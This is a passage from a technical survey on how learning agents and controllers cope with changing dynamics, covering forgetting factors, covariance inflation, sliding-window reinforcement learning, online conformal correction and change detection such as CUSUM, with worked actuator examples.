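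The estimate stays at 1 during the silence, so nothing looks wrong. Then the agent sends a small command, u = 0.05, and the noise is −0.1, which is one standard deviation. Before the silence, this reading would have moved the estimate by 0.00005. Now it moves the estimate by 0.74, to 0.26. If the agent trusts this estimate and wants a response of 1, it sends 1/0.26, or about 3.8, and gets a response of 3.8 from a valve that breaks above 1.2. The interval is now about 0.26 ± 2.4, so an agent that planned for every value in it would avoid this mistake. But that agent would have to be very cautious, because it has discarded what it learned from earlier data.

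Readings can keep arriving and still leave some directions without information. In the earlier example of two valves feeding one pipe, an agent that always opens both valves equally learns about the sum of their gains but not the difference, so its information about the difference decays. Inputs that avoid this are persistently exciting. This means that there are a window length N and a positive α such that, for every starting step j,

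$$\sum_{i=j}^{j+N} X_i X_i^\top \succeq \alpha I$$

In words, every window of N + 1 readings contains at least a minimum amount of information about every direction.

Good control makes this condition harder to meet, because a controller that holds a system steady sends nearly constant commands. Models with many features have the same effect. *Covariance-Regulated Recursive Koopman Learning for Nonlinear Systems with Uncertain Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) describes robot models that are linear in a long list of functions of the robot's state. Some of these functions respond only near one point in the state space, so when the robot is elsewhere, the agent forgets what it learned near that point.

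Goel and colleagues fitted a model with ten parameters to a system whose input was the sum of three sine waves, which provides information about only six directions in parameter space. With a forgetting factor of λ = 0.999, the information about the other four directions shrank until rounding errors made the estimate diverge, even though the data had no noise.

### Forgetting only where new data arrive

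Directional forgetting discounts old information only in the directions that the current reading informs. Lai and Bernstein (2024), in *SIFt-RLS*, split V into a part that the features X inform and a remainder, and apply λ only to the first part. For a single reading, the update is

$$V_t = V_{t-1} - (1-\lambda)\frac{V_{t-1}X_tX_t^\top V_{t-1}}{X_t^\top V_{t-1}X_t} + X_tX_t^\top$$

The agent skips the update if the squared length of X is below a threshold ε. In the two-valve example, it would discount and renew only its information about the sum. Lai and Bernstein prove that, even without persistent excitation, the largest eigenvalue of V⁻¹ never exceeds the larger of (1 − λ)/ε and its initial value. With λ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the first limit is 1, whereas V⁻¹ reached 232 in the idle actuator.

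Goel and colleagues' variable-direction forgetting is similar. It applies λ only to the eigenvectors of V about which the new reading is informative enough. On the problem with ten parameters, this kept the estimate bounded, but the estimate still didn't reach the true values because no forgetting rule can supply data about the four missing directions.

Directional forgetting assumes that nothing changes in a direction without new data. Suppose the technician replaces the motor during the 1,000 idle steps, and the gain becomes 2. Ordinary forgetting would have widened the interval far beyond 2. With directional forgetting, the interval is still 1 ± 0.014, so the agent sends 1.18 and gets a response of about 2.4. The Kalman filter with process noise widens the interval by an intermediate amount. Its variance grows by a fixed amount Q per idle step instead of a fixed percentage, so with the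 Q used earlier, its half-width would grow from 0.02 to 0.065. That would cover the change in gain of a slowly wearing motor, but it would still exclude the new motor's gain of 2.

Shin and Lee (2020), in *A New Exponential Forgetting Algorithm for Recursive Least-Squares Parameter Estimation*, note that directional methods also generally converge more slowly than ordinary forgetting, and that some can stop tracking changes in certain directions altogether. They instead discount old data in every direction and add a small multiple δ of the identity matrix to V at every step. V then cannot fall below δ/(1 − λ). With δ = 0.01 and λ = 0.99, that floor is 1, and the reading that moved the estimate by 0.74 would move it by only 0.005. The added term has the same effect as a weak measurement at each step that matches the current estimate, whether or not the estimate is right.

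Another option is to forget towards a trusted starting model. Lazar (2026), in *Adaptive Koopman Predictive Control without Persistent Excitation via Matrix Normal Invariant Priors*, moves the estimate a little way back towards a model fitted in advance at every step, and the covariance back towards its initial value Q:

$$\hat\theta \leftarrow \theta_0 + \rho(\hat\theta - \theta_0), \qquad P \leftarrow \rho^2 P + (1-\rho^2)Q$$

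Here ρ is slightly below 1 and P corresponds to V⁻¹. Between steps, P lies between (1 − ρ²)Q and Q whatever the inputs, so it cannot wind up or collapse.

Lazar compared these rules in simulations where a system changed for a while and then returned to its original behaviour. One simulation used a small system with four parameters, whose target was constant when each change happened. Another used a wheeled robot that drove a figure of eight, encountered extra slip and friction, and stopped twice for eight seconds. The table gives median tracking errors over 15 runs, in thousandths for the small system and in centimetres for the robot.

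| Rule | Small system, changed | Small system, after return | Robot, changed | Robot, after return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 46.0 | 1.8 | 11.32 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary forgetting | 8.9 | 16.7 | 5.41 | 2.84 |
| Directional forgetting (Lai and Bernstein) | 4.0 | 4.7 | 5.74 | 3.40 |
| Forgetting towards the starting model | 3.0 | 3.4 | 2.59 | 0.70 |

In the small system, ordinary forgetting wound up while the target was constant and overreacted when it began to move again. Directional forgetting prevented this but gave no advantage on the robot. Forgetting towards the starting model did best among the adaptive rules, but the test suited it because every system eventually returned to that model. If a system changed permanently, the estimate would stay biased towards the old model. The pull towards an imperfect starting model also increases the error before any change. In a third simulation,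 of a power station, the error before the fault was 0.05 degrees with this rule and 0.03 with ordinary forgetting.

### Loosening old constraints

An agent with a hard noise bound can forget by loosening its old constraints. Tanaskovic, Fagiano and Gligorovski (2017), in *Adaptive model predictive control for constrained, linear time varying systems*, assume that the engineer knows how much the parameters can change in one step. For the actuator at u = 1, let v be the largest possible change in the gain. A reading from a steps ago then limits the current gain to

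$$|\theta_t - y_{t-a}| \le W + a\,v$$

As a constraint ages, it loosens until newer ones make it redundant, so the agent can keep only a fixed number of recent readings. The set never grows beyond the initial set, which rules out windup. Tanaskovic and colleagues prove that the set always contains the current parameters if the noise bound, the rate bound and the initial set are valid.

With W = 0.173, uniform noise and a rate bound of v = 0.0001, the actuator's interval settles at an average width of about 0.015 if the gain stays constant. The width grows roughly as the square root of v, so quadrupling v would double it. If the gain jumps from 1 to 2, it violates the bound and the set becomes empty. Tanaskovic and colleagues suggest restarting from the initial set when this happens. But if the gain drifts somewhat faster than v, the set can exclude the true gain for a while before becoming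 empty.

A controller that plans ahead also has to allow for changes during the plan. Tanaskovic and colleagues' controller loosens the constraints further for each future step and requires the last step of the plan to be safe for every model in the initial set. This guarantees it can always find another safe plan, but makes it somewhat more cautious.

In a simulation of three connected water tanks whose valves slowly changed position, the controller kept every water level within its limits, while a similar controller using least squares with λ = 0.9 violated one. The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of forgetting, because the second controller planned with a single estimate and ignored its uncertainty. With λ = 0.9, its effective memory was also just ten readings, from which it had to estimate 24 coefficients per output.

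### How long a memory

The best memory length balances noise against lag. If the actuator's gain drifts by v per step and the agent has an effective memory of N readings, its squared error is on average about

$$(vN)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{2N}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. This is smallest at N = (σ/2v)^(2/3). For the drift of 0.0001, that is about 63 readings, or λ ≈ 0.984. If the drift were eight times slower, the best memory would be four times as long.

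Bandit agents face the same trade-off. In *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions*, Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026) analyse it by treating drift as misspecification. They divide T rounds into blocks of length Δ, and the agent discards all its data at the end of each block. Within each block, they treat the drifting linear bandit as a fixed but misspecified one, with the parameter held at its starting value. If no action vector is longer than 1, this fixed model mispredicts rewards by at most the distance the parameter travels during the block, so the misspecification level ε is at most that distance.

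The agent doesn't know this level, which differs from block to block, so it uses the master algorithm of Foster and colleagues described earlier. Leaving out logarithms and the number of features, the regret in a block is of order √Δ + εΔ. There are about T/Δ blocks, and their distances add up to at most the path length over all rounds, here written P_T, so the total is of order

$$\frac{T}{\sqrt{\Delta}} + \Delta P_T$$

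The first term is the regret from relearning after every block, and the second is the regret from drift within blocks. The two terms are equal at Δ = (T/P_T)^(2/3), which gives dynamic regret of order T^(2/3)P_T^(1/3). The best block length depends on the drift rate in the same way as the actuator's best memory does.

With a million rounds and a path length of 1, the best block length is 10,000, which makes each term 10,000. Blocks of 100 rounds would raise the first term to 100,000, while a single block would raise the second to a million. Earlier guarantees for methods based on LinUCB, with restarts or gradually fading weights, were of order T^(3/4)P_T^(1/4), which is about 31,600 here. That rate results if the drift term is Δ^(3/2)P_T instead of ΔP_T. According to a lower bound by Cheung and colleagues, no algorithm can improve on the new exponents of T and P_T. The upper bound is still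 larger than the lower bound by a factor of d^(1/6), where d is the number of features. For 64 features, that factor is 2.

Other methods had already reached T^(2/3)P_T^(1/3) when the same actions are available in every round. The new result also covers available actions that change, as when the advertisements an advertiser can show depend on the user. This case is harder because the best available action can change between rounds even if the parameter stays constant.

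The agent has to know P_T in advance to set the block length. Overestimating P_T does much less harm than underestimating it. In the example, with blocks of 10,000, the two terms add up to 11,250 if the true path length is 1/8, compared with 10,000 for the best block length. If the true path length is 8, they add up to 90,000, compared with 40,000 for the best block length.

An agent that doesn't know the path length P_T can run a second bandit algorithm on top of the first to try different block lengths. Cheung and colleagues' version adds a term of order T^(3/4) to the regret bound. Over a million rounds, that is about 31,600, which is more than the regret from the drift itself unless P_T exceeds about 32.

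The proof also requires the parameter's whole path to be fixed before the agent starts, so the parameter cannot depend on the agent's past actions, although the set of available actions can. This requirement would exclude, for example, customers whose preferences shift because of the advertisements the agent shows them.

Knowing the path length P_T is enough to limit regret but not to build a useful safe set. A path length of 1 allows a single jump of size 1 in any round, so until that jump happens, a set guaranteed to contain the next parameter must extend at least 1 from the current parameter in every direction. Tanaskovic and colleagues can keep a much smaller set because they assume a limit on the change in each step.

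## Making the set wider again

Forgetting widens a set by giving old data less weight. An agent can also keep its estimate and enlarge the set around it, by a fixed amount at every step or by an amount that depends on its recent errors. Weather forecasters have used this kind of re-inflation since the late 1990s to keep ensemble Kalman filters from diverging.

### Covariance inflation

Attia and Constantinescu (2018), in *An Optimal Experimental Design Framework for Adaptive Inflation and Covariance Localization*, describe the two most popular forms. Before each update, the filter replaces its forecast variance P^f with

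$$c\,P^f \;\;\text{(multiplicative)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad P^f + d \;\;\text{(additive)}$$

where c is slightly above 1 and d slightly above 0. In an ensemble, multiplicative inflation pushes every forecast away from the ensemble's mean by a factor of √c. With c = 1.21, a forecast 2 degrees warmer than the mean becomes 2.2 degrees warmer.

Multiplicative inflation keeps the correlations between places, so it suits an ensemble whose spread has the right pattern but is too small. It can't create spread where there is none, so if all 20 forecasts have the same sea temperature because the model holds it fixed, they still have the same sea temperature after inflation. Additive inflation adds variance to every quantity, as process noise does, so it can cover errors that the ensemble doesn't contain. In its simplest form it also weakens correlations. If two places each have a variance of 1 and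 a correlation of 0.8, adding 0.5 to each variance lowers the correlation to 0.53, and a measurement in one place then provides less information about the other.

For a constant parameter, multiplicative inflation is the same as forgetting with λ = 1/c. The actuator's variance settles at R(1 − 1/c) and the Kalman gain at 1 − 1/c. If c is too close to 1, the estimate falls behind a drift while the interval stays narrow, as happens when λ is too close to 1. A value of c = 2 is too large because each new reading moves the estimate halfway to that reading, so the estimate mostly follows the noise. When the actuator's gain is constant, the typical error is eight times as large as with c = 1.01. Like forgetting, multiplicative inflation also winds up when no data arrive, whereas additive inflation adds only d per step.

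Whether a filter needs inflation depends on where its errors come from. Raanes, Bocquet and Carrassi (2019), in *Adaptive covariance inflation in the ensemble Kalman filter by Gaussian scale mixtures*, trace part of the need to sampling error. Suppose the true forecast variance and the measurement variance are both 2, so the variance after the update should be 1. If a small ensemble estimates the forecast variance as 1 half the time and 3 the other half, its estimate is right on average. But the updated variances are 0.67 and 1.2, which average 0.93, so the filter is slightly overconfident.

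In a simulation with 40 ensemble members and a nonlinear model, Raanes and colleagues found an average of 0.98 instead of 1. The bias is small, and they reject the common idea that it alone makes the ensemble collapse. But in chaotic systems, an ensemble that is too narrow may grow too slowly between measurements, which leaves it narrower still. With a linear model and an update that adds no random noise, the sampling errors died out by themselves, and inflation would only have made the estimates worse.

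Inflation alone also fails if the ensemble has too few members. A standard test model with 40 variables has 14 directions in which errors do not decay. An ensemble of 14 or fewer members cannot represent all of them, and inflating it does not add the missing directions. Such a filter diverges unless it also ignores correlations between distant places.

### Letting forecast errors set the factor

Forecasters usually find a fixed factor by trial and error, sometimes at great expense. An adaptive filter estimates it from the gap δ between each measurement and its forecast. If the forecast variance should be c times larger, δ² averages cP^f + R, which gives the estimate

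$$\hat c = \frac{\delta^2 - R}{P^f}$$

In the actuator example, a technician replaces the motor after 1,000 readings. The forecast variance is then 0.00001, and the first reading from the new motor differs from the forecast by about 1. With R = 0.01, the rule multiplies the forecast variance by 99,000. The Kalman gain rises to 0.99, the estimate moves from 1 to 1.99, and the half-width grows to about 0.2. The interval contains the new motor's gain after one reading instead of 26 million. But a single faulty reading of 2 from the old motor would have had the same effect.

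A single error also gives a poor estimate in calmer times. If the forecast variance is correct and equal to R, the rule gives a negative factor 52% of the time. Filters therefore combine many measurements. With 100 independent measurements, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.28, where the correct factor is 1. Many filters also smooth the factor over time, which protects them against glitches but delays their response to a real jump. Raanes and colleagues combined an adaptive factor for model error with a separate correction for sampling error. In tests on a simplified model of the atmosphere, this combination was consistently but only moderately more accurate than existing adaptive methods.

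Error-driven inflation treats every surprise as extra variance in the state, which is wrong for the curved actuator. If the agent alternates between u = 1 and u = 2, least squares settles at 1.54 and its predictions miss by 0.24 and 0.12. Under very strong inflation, the estimate follows the latest reading and flips between 1.3 and 1.6, so it always fits the last command instead of the next one. The interval is wider, but the prediction errors grow to 0.3 and 0.6. Raanes and colleagues advise using any knowledge of the errors, such as a known bias, before using multiplicative inflation.

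### Why the tightest sets can mislead an optimistic agent

In a changing bandit, an optimistic agent can average its recent rewards over a sliding window and put the narrowest valid interval around each average. Cheung and colleagues found that this recipe can break down in a Markov decision process, where the agent also has to move between states. The relevant quantity is the diameter. For each pair of states, take the policy that gets from the first to the second in the fewest steps on average. The diameter is the largest of these averages:

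$$D = \max_{s \neq s'} \min_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\text{steps from } s \text{ to } s' \text{ under } \pi\right]$$

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, starting in a bad state instead of a good one reduces the agent's total reward by at most about D, because the agent can reach the good state in D steps. An error in a transition probability therefore reduces total reward by at most about D times the size of the error. The regret bound for an optimistic agent holds only if at least one model in the uncertainty set has a small diameter.

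The counterexample has two states, each with two actions, and a system that alternates between regimes A and B every 250 steps. In either regime, one action in each state keeps the agent there and the other moves it to the other state, so the true diameter is always 1. The agent uses a window of the last 1,000 steps.

| Action | In regime A | In regime B | Times tried | Times it moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
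| a₁, in state 1 | stays | moves | 251 | 1 |
| a₂, in state 1 | moves | stays | 249 | 0 |
| b₁, in state 2 | stays | moves | 251 | 1 |
| b₂, in state 2 | moves | stays | 249 | 0 |

The agent starts in state 1 and plays a₁, which keeps it there for 250 steps. The regime changes to B, and a₁ takes the agent to state 2, where it plays b₂ and stays until step 500. The regime then returns to A just as the agent switches to b₁, which now keeps it in state 2. At step 751, under regime B again, b₁ takes the agent back to state 1. It plays a₂ there and stays until the end of the window.

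In the agent's averaged data, the best action for leaving either state works once in 251 tries, so the estimated diameter is 251. For a window of length W, the estimate is W/4 + 1. The averages match neither regime because the agent mostly tried each action when that action had no effect.

A confidence set around the averages includes more favourable models, but it narrows as the window W grows. Cheung and colleagues prove that every model in the set has a diameter of at least order √(W/log W). By their formula, with a 5% failure probability and a run of 100 million steps, a window of 1,000 still allows a model in which the agent can cross in under two steps on average. With a window of a million, even the most favourable model needs about 52 steps. Cheung and colleagues believe that the difficulty is fundamental, although the example shows only that the usual proof fails, not that an agent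 with tight sets must have high regret.

### A margin on the transition probabilities

Their algorithm, SWUCRL2-CW, adds a fixed margin η to the sets for transition probabilities. For each state and action, it considers every distribution p over next states that satisfies

$$\|p - \hat p\|_1 \le 2\sqrt{\frac{2S\log(SAT/\delta)}{N}} + \eta$$

where p̂ is the average over the window, N the number of tries in the window, S the number of states, A the number of actions per state, T the total number of steps and δ the allowed probability of failure. In the example, η = 0.2 always leaves room for a model in which the agent leaves its state with probability 0.1. Crossing then takes at most ten steps under that model, however long the window is.

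The proof works even if the widened set excludes the true model. If the current transition probabilities are in the set when the agent computes a new policy, the set contains a model whose diameter is at most D_max, the largest true diameter, and the usual argument for optimism applies. If they are outside the set, they must have changed by more than η within the window. The variation budget for transitions, B_p, limits how often this can happen, and the total regret from these failures is of order B_pW/η. A larger margin makes failures rarer but adds up to about D_maxη to the regret per step, because the agent can be optimistic about models further from the truth.

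With the best window and margin, dynamic regret is, up to logarithms, of order

$$S^{2/3}\sqrt{A}\;D_{\max}\,\left(B\,T^3\right)^{1/4}$$

where B is the total budget, the sum of B_p and the budget for changes in rewards, B_r. Sixteen times as much change only doubles the bound. A run 16 times as long with the same budgets has eight times the regret, so the average loss per step halves.

The best window and margin depend on the budgets, which an agent rarely knows. Cheung and colleagues therefore add a second layer, BORL (bandit over reinforcement learning), which cuts the run into blocks and restarts SWUCRL2-CW in each block with a window and margin from a fixed grid. After each block, BORL uses the block's total reward to update the probability of choosing each pair. For the two-state system and 100 million steps, there are 120 pairs and about 1,485 blocks. The agent's earlier choices determine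 the state in which a block starts, so BORL needs a bandit algorithm that can handle an environment that reacts to its choices. The regret bound is of the same order as with known budgets. A single window and margin chosen without knowing the budgets would give a bound proportional to B_r + B_p rather than to its fourth root.

*Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2019) shows that no margin is needed if, for any two states, one fixed action always leads from the first to the second with probability at least ζ. The average of that probability over the window is then also at least ζ, and regret grows as T^(2/3) instead of T^(3/4), with 1/ζ in place of D_max. A shop that can fully restock its shelf meets this condition if every level of demand has some minimum probability. The two-state example does not meet it because the action that moves the agent keeps changing.

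The guarantee covers total reward, not safety. In the example with a window of a million steps, the set with η = 0.2 excludes both real regimes, so its worst case is not a lower bound on the reward the agent will get.

### Widening after a miss

Online conformal correction adjusts a set's width using nothing but a record of hits and misses. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, start with any model that makes predictions. At each step, the agent puts an interval around the prediction that is wide enough to contain a share 1 − αₜ of its recent errors. It then observes the outcome and updates

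$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$$

where α is the target miss rate, err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and γ is here a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. One miss balances nine hits.

The long-run guarantee assumes nothing about the data. If αₜ falls below 0, the interval becomes the whole line, so the next outcome cannot be a miss and αₜ rises again. Likewise, if it exceeds 1, the set is empty and the next outcome must be a miss. So αₜ always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and adding up the updates gives

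$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{\gamma T}$$

With these settings and α₁ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 181/T. The miss rate could still be 28% after 1,000 steps, but at most 11.8% after 10,000. A larger step size tightens the bound but makes the interval's width fluctuate more. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives a version that adapts to the size of the changes, which need not be known in advance.

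Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of share prices. With a fixed α, the intervals failed to cover Fannie Mae's volatility during the 2008 financial crisis. With the update, coverage over each two-year stretch stayed as close to 90% as it would if each interval independently had a 90% chance of covering the true value. They plotted four of the 12 stocks they examined, choosing ones where the fixed method clearly failed, but they report that the adaptive method did well on all 12.

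The corrected set contains outcomes, not parameters, and its width reflects only the inputs the agent has used. If the agent predicts 1.54u for the curved actuator and always sends u = 1, its 90% interval settles at about ±0.37, wide enough for the model's error of 0.24 plus noise. When the agent first sends u = 3, the prediction is off by 1.08.

### A test against SafeOpt

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) applies the idea to SafeOpt, whose guarantee depends on an assumed norm. Its algorithm, D-SAFE-BOCP, keeps SafeOpt's Gaussian process but sets the width β of the confidence band from a running score that rises after each unsafe trial and falls after each safe one. If the score reaches 1, β becomes infinite, and the algorithm may only try settings that the engineer already knew to be safe. The share of unsafe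 trials therefore cannot exceed the target, whatever the true function is, as long as the algorithm observes without noise whether each trial was safe.

In the main test, the Gaussian process assumed bumps three times too wide, while SafeOpt used the true norm, calculated for the correct bumps. Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 30% of the 50 trials to be unsafe and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. SafeOpt's share of unsafe trials exceeded this limit for a significant part of the run before falling below it, while D-SAFE-BOCP's stayed within the limit throughout. D-SAFE-BOCP also reached 97.5% of the best possible performance by trial 20, while SafeOpt reached 94.5% by trial 25.

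SafeOpt made no unsafe trials, however, when its assumptions held. With the correct bumps and a large enough norm, it reached about 83% of the best performance in 20 trials. D-SAFE-BOCP, with a target of 10% unsafe trials, reached 84.5%. An engineer who trusted the model would gain little by accepting two unsafe trials out of 20.

When safety readings are noisy, a variant counts a trial as safe only if its reading clears the limit by a set margin. For 25 trials, Gaussian noise and 90% confidence, the margin is about 2.6 standard deviations. The variant requires a bound on how often large errors occur, so it is no longer free of assumptions.

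### Online conformal correction in control

In robotics, the prediction often comes from a world model, a neural network that predicts how the robot's surroundings will respond to its actions. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) measure how far each prediction is from the state that the robot infers from its next camera image. They use conformal correction to draw a ball around the next prediction. A safety filter evaluates the worst state in that ball and overrides the robot's planned action if that state is too dangerous.

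They tested this on a simulated car that entered a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. One existing filter relied on disagreement among several predictions, but in the slippery area the predictions still agreed, although all were wrong. Another checked whether its safety values were consistent with the world model's predictions, but they can be consistent even if the model is wrong. Both filters let the car collide. With Cao and Bansal's filter, the ball around the prediction grew and the filter steered the car away in time.

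Cao and Bansal limit the ball's radius because a very large ball would contain states that make no physical sense. With this limit, the set can no longer grow to include everything after repeated misses, so the original proof does not apply. Their theorem instead assumes that a new run is exchangeable with the runs used to choose the limit, meaning it could equally well have been one of them. If none of those runs had slippery areas, a new run with a slippery area violates this assumption.

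A controller can also cause its own distribution shift, because adopting a new error bound changes its behavior and takes it to states where the model's errors may be larger. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) therefore updates the bound only between episodes and limits how much the errors can grow with each change of policy. For controllers that keep relearning their model, *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) computes a margin that covers several future steps at once, since a plan depends on the accumulated error. In model-based reinforcement learning, *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) uses an adaptive conformal margin to tighten a safety constraint. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction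 Intervals* (2026) points out that the usual symmetric interval can make a controller needlessly cautious.

### An average does not prevent a catastrophe

A miss rate of 1% allows 100 misses in 10,000 steps, and it does not limit how large they are or when they happen. If any response above 1.2 breaks the valve, one miss may be enough to break it. The correction comes only after a miss, so it cannot protect the agent from the first command after a technician replaces the motor. Zhang and colleagues also tested their algorithm on film recommendations, counting any rating below 4 out of 5 as unsafe. A few bad recommendations are acceptable if they help find good films, but the same guarantee would allow a quadrotor to crash in 30% of its trials.

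Misses can also come in clusters. With the settings of the main SafeOpt test and a starting score of 0, an unsafe trial raises D-SAFE-BOCP's score by about 1.45 and a safe one lowers it by about 0.55. After five safe trials, the score is −2.76. The next unsafe trial leaves it negative, so the algorithm still uses no safety margin, and a second unsafe trial in a row raises β to only 0.18. A run of safe trials therefore makes the algorithm less cautious when conditions may have changed.

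The correction also depends on observing the true outcome. Yang, Kim and Park (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization*, study the case where the agent sees that outcome only if it falls inside the set. They treat each candidate set as an arm of a bandit and still control the long-run miss rate. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) criticises online conformal methods in control for guaranteeing safety only on average over time. It proposes using incoming data to certify a controller's robustness margin with a guarantee that holds at all times simultaneously, like that of a confidence sequence.

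## Detecting that something has changed

Forgetting and inflation usually reduce the agent's precision somewhat even while nothing changes. A change detector lets the agent keep a narrow set until the data give clear evidence of a change, when the detector raises an alarm. Small changes are hard to detect. Suppose the actuator's gain jumps from 1 to 1.05 while the agent sends u = 1. The jump is half a standard deviation of the noise, so no single reading reveals it.

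A detector can raise an alarm when nothing has changed, or react slowly to a real change. Statisticians measure false alarms by the average run length, which is the average number of steps until an alarm if no change ever happens. They measure slowness by the detection delay, which is the average number of steps from the change to the alarm. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the trade-off with simulated readings whose standard deviation is 1 and whose mean rises from 0 to 0.1 at step 500. With an alarm threshold of 2, the detector reacted 60 steps after the change. A threshold of 1 would have allowed a faster reaction, but it gave a false alarm at step 112.

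### CUSUM

That detector was CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which Page introduced in 1954. It needs to know the distribution of the readings before the change, f₀, and after it, f₁. It keeps a running score W and works as follows:

1. Start with W = 0.
2. After each reading x, compute the log-likelihood ratio ℓ(x) = log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)), which is positive if the reading fits f₁ better.
3. Add ℓ(x) to W, and reset W to 0 if the result is negative.
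4. Raise an alarm if W has reached the threshold b.

The reset in step 3 stops a long quiet period from building up a negative score that later evidence would have to overcome. If the readings are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and the mean shifts from 0 to δ, then

$$\ell(x) = \delta x - \frac{\delta^2}{2}$$

This averages −δ²/2 before the change and +δ²/2 after it, so W stays near zero until the change and then climbs. It takes about 2b/δ² steps to reach the threshold b. With b = 9.2, that is about 74 steps for a shift of 0.5 and about 1,840 for a shift of 0.1.

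For the actuator, the jump from 1 to 1.05 is a shift of 0.5. If the agent had averaged all its readings, including 1,000 from before the jump, its 95% interval would have needed about 64,000 readings after the jump to include the new gain. After a jump to 1.01, which is a shift of 0.1, the interval would include the new gain within about 1,600 readings, and CUSUM would be no faster.

The threshold of 9.2, roughly the natural logarithm of 10,000, guarantees an average of about 10,000 steps or more before a false alarm. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives the general bound, which is e^b steps for a threshold of b. The bound can be derived from a sum with one term for each step at which a change might have begun. Each term is the product of the likelihood ratios f₁/f₀ of all readings from that step on. While nothing has changed, each likelihood ratio averages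 1, so the sum grows by 1 per step on average and takes at least 10,000 steps on average to reach 10,000. CUSUM raises an alarm when the largest term reaches about 10,000, which cannot happen before the sum reaches that level.

The bound is conservative. By a standard approximation, the actual average time to a false alarm is about 140,000 steps for a shift of 0.5. A threshold of about 6.6 would be enough for an average of 10,000 steps, and it would cut the detection delay to about 49 steps.

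Making false alarms much rarer adds relatively little delay. To guarantee a million steps between them instead of 10,000, the agent raises the threshold from 9.2 to 13.8, which makes the delay only 50% longer. No detector can do much better when false alarms must be very rare. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies CUSUM to text from language models, explains why. Each reading after the change adds, on average, evidence equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, and the detector needs a total of ln γ to keep false alarms γ steps apart.

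An average can hide many early false alarms, though. A detector that raises an alarm at step 1 half the time, and otherwise at step 20,000, also averages 10,000 steps. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) shows that detectors based on totals like the one above cannot raise early false alarms this often. Such a total is an e-detector, meaning that whenever the agent stops, the total's expected value is at most the expected number of steps so far. If the alarm threshold for the total is 10,000, the chance of a false alarm in the first t steps is at most t/10,000, or 1% for the first 100 steps.

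### When the size of the shift is unknown

CUSUM works badly if the agent expects the wrong shift. If it expects 0.5 but the mean rises by 0.2, ℓ averages 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.125 = −0.025 even after the change. The score still tends to fall, so only a run of high noise sets off the alarm, after about 830 steps on average. A detector designed for 0.2 would need about 460. If the mean falls instead, an alarm becomes even less likely than before the change.

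The generalized likelihood ratio test avoids this by trying every possible shift as well as every possible starting step k. For Gaussian readings with a known mean of 0 before the change, the best-fitting shift is the average of the readings since step k, and the score becomes

$$\max_{k \le n} \frac{\left(\sum_{i=k}^{n} x_i\right)^2}{2(n-k+1)}$$

After a shift of δ, the statistic grows by about δ²/2 per step, as fast as a CUSUM tuned to δ in advance. The threshold has to be somewhat higher, because noise is more likely to resemble a shift when the shift can be of any size.

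The agent also has to recompute the score for every starting step, which takes longer as readings accumulate. Xie and colleagues describe a version that considers only recent starting steps, and note that it can be nearly optimal if the window is long enough. With a window of 200 readings and a threshold of 9.2, this version will usually miss any shift below about 0.3, because 200 readings do not contain enough evidence to reach the threshold.

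Both tests assume that the agent knows the distribution before the change. A learning agent usually has only an estimate of it.

### Confidence sequences that stop overlapping

A confidence sequence provides a test that needs neither the old value nor the new one. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2021), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give a formula for readings whose noise has tails no heavier than a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. With probability at least 1 − α, the true mean is within

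$$1.7\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log\log(2t) + 0.72\log(10.4/\alpha)}{t}}$$

of the average at every time t. If the mean is constant, all these intervals contain it at once, so their intersection does too. An agent can therefore keep the running intersection, which is never wider than the latest interval and may be much narrower.

If the mean drifts, the running intersection can become empty, as a consistent parameter set can under a hard noise bound. Howard and colleagues recommend the ordinary intervals in that case. They also discuss an existing method for online experiments that treats an empty intersection as a sign of change and discards all earlier data. For the actuator with α = 0.05, this would widen the interval from ±0.013 after 1,000 readings to ±0.32 after the first new one. Howard and colleagues object that such a sudden change from high precision to near ignorance is hard to interpret,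 and that the interval may be misleading just before the reset. The running intersection is narrowest just before it becomes empty, so if the gain jumped from 1 to 2, the agent would be most certain of a gain slightly above 1 just before it detected the change.

A single running intersection also reacts slowly, because the later intervals average old and new readings. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) shows that the detection delay grows roughly as the square root of the time before the change.

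Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation*, detect a change by starting a new confidence sequence at every step and keeping all the old ones. The detector raises an alarm when no value lies in all the sequences. Sequences started after a change use only new readings, so they quickly narrow around the new value, while the oldest sequence has already narrowed around the old one.

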